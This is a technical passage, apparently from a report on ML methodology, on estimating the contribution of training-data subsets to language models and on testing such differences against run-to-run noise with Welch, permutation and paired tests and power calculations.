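Five trained models give every subset's Shapley value to within a third of a point. When two subsets overlap, the overlap affects only the measured contribution of the one added later, so reversing the order shifts that effect to the other subset. If subsets interacted only in pairs, averaging the contributions from one order and its reverse would give the exact Shapley values from 2n − 1 trained models. For ten subsets, that is 19 models instead of 1,023.

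The estimates are noisy because each gain is the difference between two single models' scores, whereas a factorial design compares means of eight models. Reusing stored scores also repeats any random error in them. If the one model trained on the full mixture happens to score a point too high, the gain for the last subset in every order will be a point too high, however many orders the researchers draw.

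### Averaging separately trained models

Assembling a model from existing ones would take the least compute of any way to get a model trained on a new combination of data. Na and colleagues tried this by averaging parameters. They first trained one model on books and Wikipedia, then trained copies of it on different parts of a collection of academic papers. To imitate a model trained on several parts together, they averaged each parameter across the copies trained on those parts. The amount of training grows only in proportion to the number of parts, because each new combination requires only averaging and testing.

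They measured the *perplexity*, which rises and falls with the loss, of the averaged models and of models actually trained on the same combinations. On text from outside sources, the correlation between the two sets of perplexities was 0.96 for pairs of parts, 0.95 for groups of three, and 0.99 for pairs of Wikipedia topics. On held-out text from the academic papers themselves, it fell to 0.85 for pairs and 0.77 for groups of three.

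When the fields of study differed in size, averaging one model per field, each trained for a different length of time, gave a correlation of only 0.79. Splitting the fields into equal units, training a model on each unit, and averaging within each field before averaging across fields raised it to 0.98. Testing all 231 pairs of 22 fields this way takes about 640 GPU-hours, compared with 2,688 for training a model on every pair.

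These figures don't cover the comparison that an ablation makes. Removing a subset changes the number of parts by one, but Na and colleagues only compared combinations with the same number of parts, and they say they did not check whether the method works when the number differs. Their validation is closer to testing a swap, such as whether it is better to add biology or history to academic papers on medicine. Such a test estimates the value of a subset relative to a replacement.

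The shared first stage also limits the method. All the copies trained on the same 42 billion tokens before they separated, and on at most 27 billion afterwards. Averaging them therefore can't show what a model would be like if it had never trained on books or Wikipedia. It is unclear how far the copies can diverge before averaging stops working.

### Keeping accounts during one run

Another approach, In-Run Data Shapley, needs only the training run the developer was going to do anyway. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which divides the credit for each training step among the examples in that step's batch.

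At each step, the training algorithm moves the parameters by −η × Σ g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z and η is the step size. Let g(test) be the gradient of the loss on some test text. Because the step is small, the test loss changes by approximately

−η × Σ g(test) · g(z).

This is a sum with one term for each example. Examples don't interact within a step, so each one's Shapley value is its own term. An example gets credit when its gradient points the same way as the test text's, so that an update that helps with one also helps with the other. A subset's share of the total fall in test loss is the sum of its documents' terms over the whole run. A more exact version adds a second-order term, which reduces the credit of examples that resemble others in the batch.

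Implemented efficiently, the simple version takes hardly longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version takes about twice as long. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. The simple version predicted the effect of a single training step to within about 10%, and the second-order version to within 4%.

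Those percentages are a poor guide to the results of ablations, though. The accounts record how the loss fell in the actual run, but the effect of removing data depends on how training would have gone without it. If a model trains on two identical archives, each gets about half of the credit, even though removing either one would make almost no difference. The examples in later batches also get all the credit for the later steps, even though those steps start from parameters that earlier text helped to shape. For a test text about mathematics, general web pages got credit in the first few steps, then negative credit, then almost none, but a model might still have learned the mathematics less well without them.

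The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Language models are generally trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. Wang and colleagues trained with a version of Adam but calculated credit as if they had used plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that the original method does not extend directly to Adam.

In one retraining test, about 16% of the texts had negative credit, and a new model trained without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. So the credits can identify text that slows training down, at least in a small model. The evidence that they rank whole subsets correctly is weaker. Min and colleagues compared predictions from a reduced version of the method with results from models retrained on different selections of data. For SciQ, a set of science questions, the rank correlation was between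 0.10 and 0.13.

### Making a model forget

When training without a subset takes too much compute, it may be possible to make the finished model forget the subset instead. In *Losing is for Cherishing*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual training objective, adjusting the parameters to make the subset's text less probable. To limit the damage, they penalize large changes to the parameters and changes to the model's output on the test set. They then use the fall in the test score as an estimate of the removal effect.

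For a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a subset of a million texts, forgetting took 5.4 minutes and training took 17.7 hours. Ma and colleagues estimate the subset's Shapley value by treating the subset and all the other data as two players. The value is the average of how much the score falls after the model forgets the subset and how much higher a model trained only on the subset scores than an untrained one.

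Ma and colleagues checked the estimates by training models without each subset and calculating the same value from real removals. The rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.28 and 0.16 on two image datasets and 0.14 on text. These correlations suggest that the method is unreliable, though Ma and colleagues take them as proof that it is reliable. Both values include the score of a model trained on the subset alone, so they should agree fairly well even if the forgetting worked badly. The text experiment also had only three subsets, far too few to test a ranking.

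The second penalty is a likely cause. It holds the model's output steady on the test set, where the researchers are also looking for a change. Even without this penalty, a model made to forget a subset probably differs from one never trained on it, as O'Brien and colleagues found with dual-use biology.

### Predicting a subset's value from gradients

A last group of methods makes one pass over the data with a trained model, then predicts the effect of training on any subset without further training. TRAK, from 2023, is a well-known early example. It treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters, compresses each example's gradient to a few hundred numbers and scores the example from these. The predicted value of a subset is the sum of its examples' scores, so a second copy of a document counts as much as the first.

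Min and colleagues designed GRASP to drop that assumption. It stores two short summaries for each training text, one of the model's internal state and one of its prediction errors. A text scores highly if both resemble the summaries for the target task. To score a subset, GRASP adds up the scores of its texts and subtracts a penalty that grows when the texts resemble each other. The researchers set the penalty's strength using separate development tasks.

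They tested the predictions against retraining, using a 50-million-parameter model and a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. They trained models on many different selections from the pool, measured the loss on five sets of questions, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual results:

| Method | Average rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with the questions | 0.05 |
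| TRAK | 0.12 |
| TracIn (gradient products at saved checkpoints) | 0.17 |
| GRASP | 0.36 |

GRASP is clearly the best of the four, and the penalty accounts for most of its lead. Without the terms for similarity and size, the correlation was 0.09. GRASP is also fast, taking about six and a half hours to prepare and then five seconds to score 100,000 selections.

Still, 0.36 is not much to base a decision on. GRASP picked the better of two data selections 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its predictions for SciQ also got worse when the selections were closer to the full pool. The correlation was about 0.5 when a selection kept between 20% and 80% of the data, 0.28 at 95% and 0.21 at 99%. The last two figures are the relevant ones for removing a small subset, such as one publisher's books.

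The correlations above 0.95 for averaged models came from a test that was probably easier, so comparing them with this result doesn't show that averaging is far more accurate. Na and colleagues ranked combinations of whole academic fields, which differ greatly in how well they match a given test text. Selections from a single web crawl probably differ much less, so they are harder for any method to rank.

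All of these methods also mostly predicted loss, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better benchmark score. Min and colleagues used several methods to choose training data for a model with a billion parameters. Data chosen by second-order In-Run Data Shapley gave a slightly lower loss on web text than randomly chosen data (2.955 vs. 2.964), but lower accuracy on SciQ (30.5% vs. 32.0%). Data chosen by GRASP did better than random data on both, with a loss of 2.942 and an accuracy of 34.0%. Only one run was reported for each, so the differences in accuracy might be chance.

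### Comparing models that already exist

The cheapest option is to analyze existing models instead of training new ones. Hundreds of models are public, and some of their developers publish the make-up of the training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) uses regression across existing models to relate their design to their performance. Such a regression includes model size and amount of training alongside the shares of different kinds of text. Its coefficient for code, for example, seems to be what a factorial experiment would have given.

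However, developers don't choose their data at random. A team that uses a lot of code may also filter its web pages more carefully, have better engineers, or have started later and learned from others' mistakes. Suppose that a large share of code adds 1 point to a model's score and careful filtering adds 3. If 80% of the models with a lot of code have carefully filtered data, compared with 20% of the others, the average scores of the two groups will differ by 1 + 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.8 points. A regression can correct for this if it includes filtering, but only where developers have described their filtering in comparable terms, and they don't publish any measure of their engineers' skill.

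Developers' skill in choosing mixtures can hide an effect as well as exaggerate it. They test mixtures before a large run, so most will settle near a share of code that works well. As with the fixed-budget formula, the regression slope will then be near zero even if removing all the code would greatly reduce performance. We can't measure that drop directly from public models if all of them trained on code. There is even less evidence for web text, since almost every general-purpose model trains on a great deal of it.

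There are also fewer independent observations than models, because developers often release one recipe in several sizes, and ten models trained on the same mixture provide little more information about it than one does. Lin and colleagues choose each model's subsets at random, so the data can't be systematically related to the skill of the team. A regression on public models can mistake the team's skill for an effect of the data, so it is better suited to suggesting which ablations to run than to replacing them.

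## How much scores vary when the data stay the same

A gap between two models' scores is weak evidence about their training data if two models trained on the same data could differ by as much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks building new training sets to raise its accuracy, then repeated one training run with two new seeds and changed nothing else. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

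Other studies have found a spread less than a tenth as large. To compare them, we need to know what each study varied and what it held fixed.

### Sources of variation

The *run-to-run variance* is the spread of scores among models that differ only in their random seeds, which set their initial parameters and the order of their training text.

The choice of documents adds variation when a subset is a sample from something larger. A researcher who trains on 10 billion tokens of a web crawl could have drawn a different 10 billion. The error estimate should include this variation if the claim is about web pages in general, but not if it is about one publisher's archive, because that set of documents is fixed.

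Scores also fluctuate from one saved checkpoint to the next. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a brief warm-up on artificial bracket sequences improves a language model. For 12 combinations of model size and data mixture, they compared the warm-up's effect at the final checkpoint with its average effect over the last six checkpoints. For an average of ten benchmarks, the two figures differed by about 0.5 points and always had the same sign. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, they differed by 1.5 points and had opposite signs in half of the combinations. In one case, the final checkpoint showed a gain of 2.9 points and the average showed a loss of 0.3.

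*Item sampling error* comes from the limited number of questions in a benchmark. A different set of questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. This error doesn't matter to someone who cares only about these particular questions, but most people want to draw a conclusion about the ability the questions are meant to test.

The format of the prompt can matter more than any of this. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model scored 54.7% on a commonsense benchmark with no worked examples in the prompt and 63.8% with five. In an ablation, every model normally gets the same prompt, so a shift that affects them all equally cancels out, but the shift may differ between models. All 12 of the fine-tuned models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked seemed to have lost commonsense ability, by 3.0 points.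 A more constrained answer format turned that loss into a gain of 1.7 points on the same questions. More seeds would not have revealed the problem, because every run had the same prompt.

### The variance of a difference

Suppose researchers train k models on mixture A and k on mixture B, each with its own seed, and test all of them on the same m questions. Let D be the difference between the two average scores. Let σ_A² and σ_B² be the run-to-run variances on a fixed set of questions, and let q_A(j) be the probability, over seeds, that a model trained on A answers question j correctly. Then

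Var(D) = (σ_A² + σ_B²)/k + Var[q_A(j) − q_B(j)]/m,

where the last variance is taken over questions. It can be expanded as

Var[q_A(j) − q_B(j)] = Var[q_A(j)] + Var[q_B(j)] − 2 Cov[q_A(j), q_B(j)].

The covariance would be zero if the two groups of models answered separate sets of questions. When they answer the same questions, it is usually large and positive, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Sharing questions therefore removes much of the item sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the run-to-run term, which shrinks only with more runs.

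For example, suppose two models each score about 50% on the same 1,000 questions. The first model is right and the second wrong on 60 questions, and the reverse is true on 40, so the gap between their scores is 2 points. If each model had answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(2 × 0.25/1,000), or 2.2 points. Because they answered the same questions, it is √((0.10 − 0.02²)/1,000), or 1.0 point.

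This calculation already includes some run-to-run noise because it uses single answers instead of probabilities, and some of the 100 disagreements would come out differently with new seeds. But it misses noise that moves many answers in the same direction, for example when one seed leaves a model worse at following the answer format.

Many papers instead report a binomial standard error for each model, √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the share of correct answers and m is the number of questions. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports both this error and the results of training a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch five times on 30 billion tokens of randomly chosen web text.

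| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation over five runs | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.51 | 1.3 |
| XStoryCloze | 1,511 | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| XWinograd | 2,325 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | 17,944 | 0.40 | 0.3 |

On five of the six benchmarks, retraining changed the score by much less than the binomial figure. All five models answered the same questions, so the luck of drawing easy or hard ones didn't add to the spread.

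TriviaQA is the exception, with a standard deviation over runs higher than the binomial standard error. If seeds changed each answer independently, the true standard deviation could not exceed that error. Five runs are too few to be sure, but the higher figure suggests that some seeds produce models that are better at trivia overall. If so, adding questions to the test would hardly reduce the noise.

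### What repeated runs have shown

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested ways of selecting web pages whose vocabulary resembles that of a benchmark. They varied the training seed and the choice of documents separately. For each of four selection methods and two web datasets, they trained models of two sizes on 70 billion tokens with three seeds. Then, for some of the methods that involve a random draw, they fixed the training seed and drew the documents three times.

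The table sets their results beside those of the other studies. Where there are several settings, the figure comes from averaging their variances.

| Study | Model | What changed between runs | Runs | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 36B, fine-tuned | seed | 3 | average of 3 Greek subjects | 4.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.34B | seed | 3 in each of 8 settings | average of 7 benchmarks | 0.40 |
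| Kim and colleagues | 3.33B | seed | 3 in each of 8 settings | average of 7 benchmarks | 0.21 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.34B and 3.33B | documents | 3 in each of 6 settings | average of 7 benchmarks | 0.38 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3B | seed | 3 | average of 10 benchmarks and 6 checkpoints | 0.25 |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.6B | text in the last 10% of training | 3 | average of 10 benchmarks | 0.1 |

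For models of one to three billion parameters trained from scratch, the standard deviation between runs seems to be typically 0.2 to 0.4 points on a broad average. The difference between two single models then has a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points. The three models that Fan and colleagues trained with and without opted-out websites scored within 0.3 points of each other on average, and three models trained on identical data could easily differ by that much.

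Kim and colleagues redrew the documents in six settings, which gave a standard deviation of 0.38. Changing the training seed instead gave 0.32 in the same settings. The 0.38 already includes the kind of noise a new seed causes, because new documents change the content of every batch and so alter the course of training even when the seed is the same. Adding the two figures as separate sources of error would count that noise twice. The small difference between them suggests that large random samples from one crawl are nearly interchangeable. Samples of a few hundred books might differ from one another much more.

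The Greek result is more than ten times as large as the others, probably for several reasons. Each model had to write out its reasoning and finish with an answer line in a set form, whereas many of the English benchmarks only compare the probabilities a model assigns to the given options. The low-scoring model left out the answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. It scored 35.6 on logic, compared with their 56.2 and 54.0. If the three subjects count equally, the lower logic score accounts for most of the fall in the average.

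Logic was also an unusually sensitive measure. The questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the score averages the share of correct answers in each class. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of "true" items the model got right from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting the other two classes, because the model answered "unknown" more often. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also suggest that sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may be more sensitive to seeds, but nobody has tested this here.

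They describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. The ±3.4 looks like a 95% margin, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.7. If so, the run-to-run standard deviation of 4.4 is about 2.5 times the sampling standard deviation.

Three runs, however, give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval around the standard deviation of 4.4 runs from 2.3 to 27.7. In Kim and colleagues' study, the standard deviations for individual settings ranged from 0.03 to 0.56, but three-run estimates would vary nearly that widely even if the true value were 0.3 in every setting. Three similar scores are therefore not enough to show that a method is unusually stable.

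### Averaging over tasks

Averaging over T benchmarks divides the noise by √T if their errors are independent, which seems to be roughly true for pretrained models. In the repeats by Gao and colleagues, a single benchmark typically had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average of ten independent benchmarks would then have a standard deviation of 0.16, and the observed value was 0.1. For Yamaguchi and colleagues, a single benchmark typically had a standard deviation of 0.6, so independent errors would give 0.2 for the average, and they observed 0.25.

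Averaging across tasks works less well when one fault, such as ignoring the requested answer format, affects several of them. With only three subjects, as in the Greek study, a large drop in one subject's score still lowers the average by a third of that drop.

Averaging across benchmarks can also hide the effect researchers are looking for. Suppose removing a subset lowers one benchmark score by 2 points and leaves nine others unchanged, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The loss on the affected benchmark is four standard deviations. In the ten-benchmark average, the loss is only 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the effect is hard to distinguish from noise. A broad average is therefore better for measuring the effect of general web text than that of biomedical papers, for example, which probably affect mainly a few benchmarks.

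### Repeating only the end of training

Repeating a full training run doubles the compute, so Gao and colleagues repeated only the final part. They were testing a method that puts each document's web address in front of its text during most of training. They trained one 1.6-billion-parameter model with the method and one without it, and the method raised the average score from 55.7 to 56.7. To estimate the noise, they finished training the ordinary model three times from the 90% point, each time with different text. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. A full run took 1,536 GPU-hours, so each extra ending took about 150.

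The 0.1-point standard deviation is probably too low. The three models share their initial parameters and their first 144 billion tokens, so chance variation in the first 90% of training can't make their scores differ. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, is also close to its minimum during the last 10%. On this schedule, those steps account for only about 2% of the learning rate summed over all of training.

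The shortcut can miss much of the variation in scores on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The standard deviation across the three endings was 0.2. But at five evenly spaced checkpoints of the original run, from 60% of training to the end, the scores were 45.8, 44.6, 44.2, 46.6 and 46.0, a standard deviation of 1.0. Some of that variation comes from the higher learning rate earlier in training, but another run could well have entered the last stretch a point higher or lower. This matters because the OpenBookQA score rose by 5.2 points with the new method, which accounted for more than half of the average gain.

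The 1.0-point gain is about seven standard deviations of a difference between two models if the standard deviation is estimated from the three endings, but more like two or three if it is estimated from the full repeats in the other studies. The better evidence that the method works is that it raised the average by between 0.2 and 1.1 points in all six combinations of model size and web dataset that Gao and colleagues tried.

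### The same seed and deterministic code

Two runs with the same seed and data can still produce different models. Chips add many numbers in parallel, and rounding makes each sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. These small differences grow over thousands of training steps. Deterministic code fixes the order so that a repeat gives exactly the same model, which helps with finding bugs, but it usually runs slower. Because v(S) is an average over seeds, a deterministic run still provides only one sample, and repeating it with the same seed doesn't make the estimate of v(S) more accurate.

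Another common hope is that using the same seed for both models in a comparison will cancel their errors. If a seed raised both scores by half a point, for example, the gap would not change. Kim and colleagues used the same three seeds for every selection method, so their results allow a small test of this. The table gives the seven-benchmark average for 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on random documents and on documents chosen by vocabulary. The scores for the third seed are calculated from the reported means.

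| Training seed | Random documents | Chosen documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 58.26 | 62.39 | 4.13 |
| 42 | 59.36 | 62.30 | 2.94 |
| 7777 | 58.93 | 62.78 | 3.85 |
| Standard deviation | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

If the errors were independent, the gap would have a standard deviation of √(0.56² + 0.26²), or 0.62, which is the value in the table. Sharing the seed therefore doesn't seem to have reduced the variation at all. The two models start with the same parameters, but their first batches already contain different text, and from then on they have little in common.

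The result may be different when the models train on nearly the same text. In the warm-up experiment, the models with and without the warm-up saw the same text in the same order after that stage. The gain in the ten-benchmark average was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the three seeds, a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise in the two models' scores were independent, the standard deviation would be about 0.3. However, on some single benchmarks, including HellaSwag, the gain varied more than the baseline score did, so three seeds aren't enough to establish whether the models share noise. Removing a small subset while keeping every other document in its place might preserve some of any shared noise, but removing a large subset almost certainly wouldn't.

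Using the same set of seeds for every mixture takes no extra compute, but it may not make comparisons between mixtures less noisy. Calculating the score gap between mixtures separately for each seed shows whether it does.

### Rating benchmarks by signal and noise

A benchmark with little noise can still be useless if every model gets about the same score. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's *signal* as the largest difference in score between any two models in a group trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the group's mean score. The *noise* is the standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints of one training run, divided by their mean. A benchmark with a high ratio of signal to noise can distinguish the models. They found that on benchmarks with higher ratios, small models' scores better predicted which data would be better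 for a large model.

The five repeated runs described above can be used to calculate a similar ratio, with noise between runs replacing noise between checkpoints. The same researchers report ten scores per benchmark for models trained on differently selected web text. On HellaSwag, these scores range from 49.3 to 60.6, a spread of 11.3 points, or 40 times the standard deviation between runs of 0.28. The ratio is 28 for TriviaQA, 16 for MMLU, 13 for ARC-Challenge, 12 for XStoryCloze and 8 for XWinograd. MMLU has the smallest standard deviation of the six but only the third-highest ratio, because these small models all score between 29.9% and 32.8% on it, not far above guessing.

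The ratio depends on which models are compared as well as on the benchmark. Much of the HellaSwag spread, for example, comes from data chosen to resemble HellaSwag. The largest difference between models also tends to grow as more models are added, even if they are all equally good. Removing one publisher's articles might change the score by 0.2 points, and even a benchmark with a ratio of 40 would be too noisy to detect that change from a single pair of runs.

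Heineman and colleagues suggest dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark, averaging scores over several checkpoints, and replacing accuracy with a continuous measure such as the loss on the correct answers. All three methods change what researchers are estimating. An average over checkpoints describes the later part of training, not only the final model. Models with different losses can also have the same accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained an ordinary model on 50% more text than the model trained with web addresses. The ordinary model had clearly lower perplexity on held-out text (12.9 compared with 13.3), but both had an average benchmark score of 56.7.

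Measuring noise between checkpoints takes only one run, and it may be a reasonable substitute for noise between seeds in ordinary pretraining. In the repeated warm-up experiment, the gain had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across the six checkpoints of a run. If those fluctuations were independent, the average of six would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, and the averaged gains varied even less than that from seed to seed. But we can't tell from the checkpoints of a single run whether the whole run would have gone wrong with another seed, as happened with one of the three Greek models.

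## Testing whether a contribution differs from zero

A model trained with books may outscore one trained without them because books help, or because its random seed happened to produce a higher score. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos judge every other effect they measured against the spread among their repeated runs, which they describe as the results of "doing nothing at all".

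For a subset i and other data S, the *null hypothesis* is

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S),

or equivalently Δᵢ(S) = 0. Both sides are averages over seeds, so the hypothesis concerns the data and the recipe rather than any two trained models. Each choice of S has its own null hypothesis. In the invented example, adding books to nothing and removing them from the full mixture are different effects, and a test of one says little about the other.

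The *p-value* is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the subset contributes nothing, because that probability also depends on how plausible a zero contribution was beforehand. A 95% *confidence interval* contains every value of the effect that a test at the 5% level would not reject.

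Suppose that scores in the invented example vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher trains one model on the full mixture and another without books, and the models score 52 and 50. The standard error of the gap is √(1 + 1), or 1.41 points, so the 2-point gap is 1.41 standard errors and p is about 0.16. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8, so books might contribute nothing, or more than twice the measured 2 points.

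That calculation treats the standard deviation as known, but one run per mixture gives no estimate of it. The researcher has to use an estimate from repeated runs elsewhere, which is itself uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calculates the effect of this uncertainty for tests of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into more interpretable pieces. If s is a standard deviation estimated from five repeats, two single scores have to differ by about 3.93 × s to be significantly different at the 5% level. Chanin's s measures the noise from repeating a test on an unchanged autoencoder, but the arithmetic is the same for training runs. If s is 1 point, the gap has to reach 3.9 points, compared with 2.8 if the researcher knew the standard deviation exactly.

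### Training runs are the observations

Many published error bars cover only the uncertainty from the benchmark's questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for these error bars and recommends comparing two models question by question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing two models, calculates how many questions a researcher needs to detect a gap of a given size between them.

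All of this is useful for choosing between two existing models. But with only one training run per mixture, a test over questions can only establish that the two models differ, not that the subset caused the difference.

With enough questions, the test will find a real difference between two models trained on identical data with different seeds. Suppose the change of seed moves the score by half a point, and exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of 40,000 questions. The standard error over questions is √(0.10/40,000), or 0.16 points, so the gap is more than three standard errors, even though the data did not cause it.

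In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated comparisons between two equally good training methods. They calculated 95% intervals by resampling test items and ignoring seeds. When seeds caused most of the variation, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Averaging over more runs didn't help, because the intervals narrowed along with the error.

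Checkpoints from the same run are not independent observations either. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, treat a training run from one seed as the unit of replication and its checkpoints as repeated measurements. They withheld the training signal for particular skills, such as responding to check in chess, then restored it at various checkpoints to see how quickly the models caught up. One of their regressions uses 312 continued runs that started from only 27 original runs. They gave each original run its own intercept so that similarities among its continuations would not count as independent evidence.

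### Five seeds against five

The usual test for two groups of runs is *Welch's t-test*, which doesn't assume that both groups have the same variance. If mixtures A and B have n_A and n_B runs, with standard deviations s_A and s_B, then

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

The researcher compares t with a bell-shaped distribution that has heavier tails when there are fewer runs. The distribution's *degrees of freedom* are roughly how much information there is for estimating the noise. The researcher calculates them with Welch's formula, using the variances and the numbers of runs.

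The comparison that Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *ReScraper* is a good one to recompute. ReScraper is a small language model that turns raw web pages into clean training text by extracting the main content and then keeping, editing, rewriting or deleting the page. They compared it with UltraX, another cleaning tool, by training 400-million-parameter models on the text each tool produced from the same 18 million web pages. The two training sets are different versions of the same data, but the test is the same as for comparing training with and without a subset. The score is the average accuracy over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect model gets 1.

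| Training text | Runs | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReScraper | 5 | 0.15392 | 0.00387 |
| UltraX | 5 | 0.14162 | 0.00356 |

The gap is 0.01230 and its standard error is √((0.00387² + 0.00356²)/5), or 0.00235. So t is 5.2, with 7.9 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.0008, which agrees with the paper's "p < 0.001". The 95% interval for the gap is 0.007 to 0.018. ReScraper's text is clearly better than UltraX's for models of this size, but the advantage is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

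A model trained on text cleaned with the FineWeb dataset's rules was a stronger competitor than UltraX at that size, scoring 0.14654 in its only run. ReScraper's five-run mean is 0.0074 higher. If the FineWeb model's score varies between runs as much as the others' scores do, the standard error of that difference is 0.0041 and p is about 0.11. The five seeds therefore don't establish that ReScraper is better, though it probably is, because it also came first at both larger model sizes, by wider margins.

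Yu and colleagues also trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with each of the tool's operations switched off, apparently once each. Disabling extraction lowered the score by 0.045, deletion by 0.024, rewriting by 0.021 and editing by 0.0065. With the larger of the two standard deviations in the table, Chanin's threshold is 0.015, which every loss except the one for editing exceeds. Larger models may vary less between runs, but even half the standard deviation would give a threshold of 0.0076, still above the loss for editing. Yu and colleagues conclude that every operation contributes, but their evidence for editing is too weak to support this.

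### Three seeds against three

A *permutation test* does not assume a particular shape for the distribution. If the data makes no difference, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary, so every way of assigning them to the runs is equally likely. The researcher calculates the gap for every assignment, and the p-value is the share of gaps at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

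There are 252 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. ReScraper's lowest score, 0.14833, is higher than UltraX's highest, 0.14545, so only the actual split and the same split with the labels swapped give a gap this large. The p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.008, which is ten times the p-value from Welch's test but still convincing.

With three runs per group, a permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/20, or 0.10, however large the gap, because six runs split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a half-billion-parameter model, with three seeds each. On one measure, the worst run with the new method beat the best run with the old one by 0.044, while no seed differed from the average of the other two by more than 0.0015. Even so, the difference can't reach significance at the 0.05 level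 in a permutation test. With four runs per group, the smallest possible p-value falls to 2/70, or about 0.03.

It would be silly to doubt that the new method works. Welch's test would give a very small p-value here because it also uses the sizes of the differences. To use them, it assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, which three runs are too few to check. The assumption looks doubtful for the three Greek models, since one scored far below the other two.

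Researchers who use the same seeds for both mixtures can run a *paired t-test* on the gap for each seed. Pairing helps only if the two scores share noise, which they didn't seem to do in the experiment by Kim and colleagues on choosing documents by vocabulary. For its three shared seeds, the paired test gives t = 10.1 with two degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.01. Welch's test has nearly the same standard error but 2.8 degrees of freedom, so its p-value is lower, about 0.003.

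The permutation version of the paired test flips the signs of the gaps in every combination. Three pairs have eight sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. The test needs at least six pairs to produce a p-value below 0.05.

### How many runs it takes

The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size. If the researcher knows the run-to-run standard deviation σ, the number of runs needed per mixture for 80% power is

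n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true effect, 1.96 is the threshold for 5% significance and 0.84 adds the margin for 80% power. For the removal effect of books, with Δ = 2 and σ = 1, this gives 3.9, or four runs.

That is too few in practice, because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same runs. With a t-test, three runs per mixture give a power of just under 50%, and five give 79%. Reaching 80% takes six runs per mixture, or twelve in total.

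The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ/Δ. An effect of 1 point would need 17 runs per mixture. More realistically, if a publisher's articles raise a broad benchmark average by 0.2 points and σ is 0.3, the comparison needs about 37 runs per mixture. At 20,000 chip-hours per run, the amount used for each model that Tice and colleagues trained, the 74 runs for both mixtures would take about 1.5 million chip-hours.

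### Precise averages

Average effects look like a way around this, because every run contributes to every estimate. Both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value are weighted sums of the scores v(S). If a combination S has weight c(S) in the sum, run-to-run standard deviation σ(S) and k(S) runs, the variance of the estimate is

Σ c(S)² × σ(S)² / k(S).

If each of the eight combinations in the invented example is scored once, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the Banzhaf value for books has a standard error of √(8/16), or 0.71 points, because it gives each score a weight of 1/4 or −1/4. The Shapley value gives the four scores with books weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the four without books the same weights with a minus sign, so its standard error is 0.75 points. (If the untrained model always scores 25, the standard errors fall to 0.66 and 0.67.) The Banzhaf and Shapley estimates, 9.75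 and 9.83, are both more than 13 standard errors from zero.

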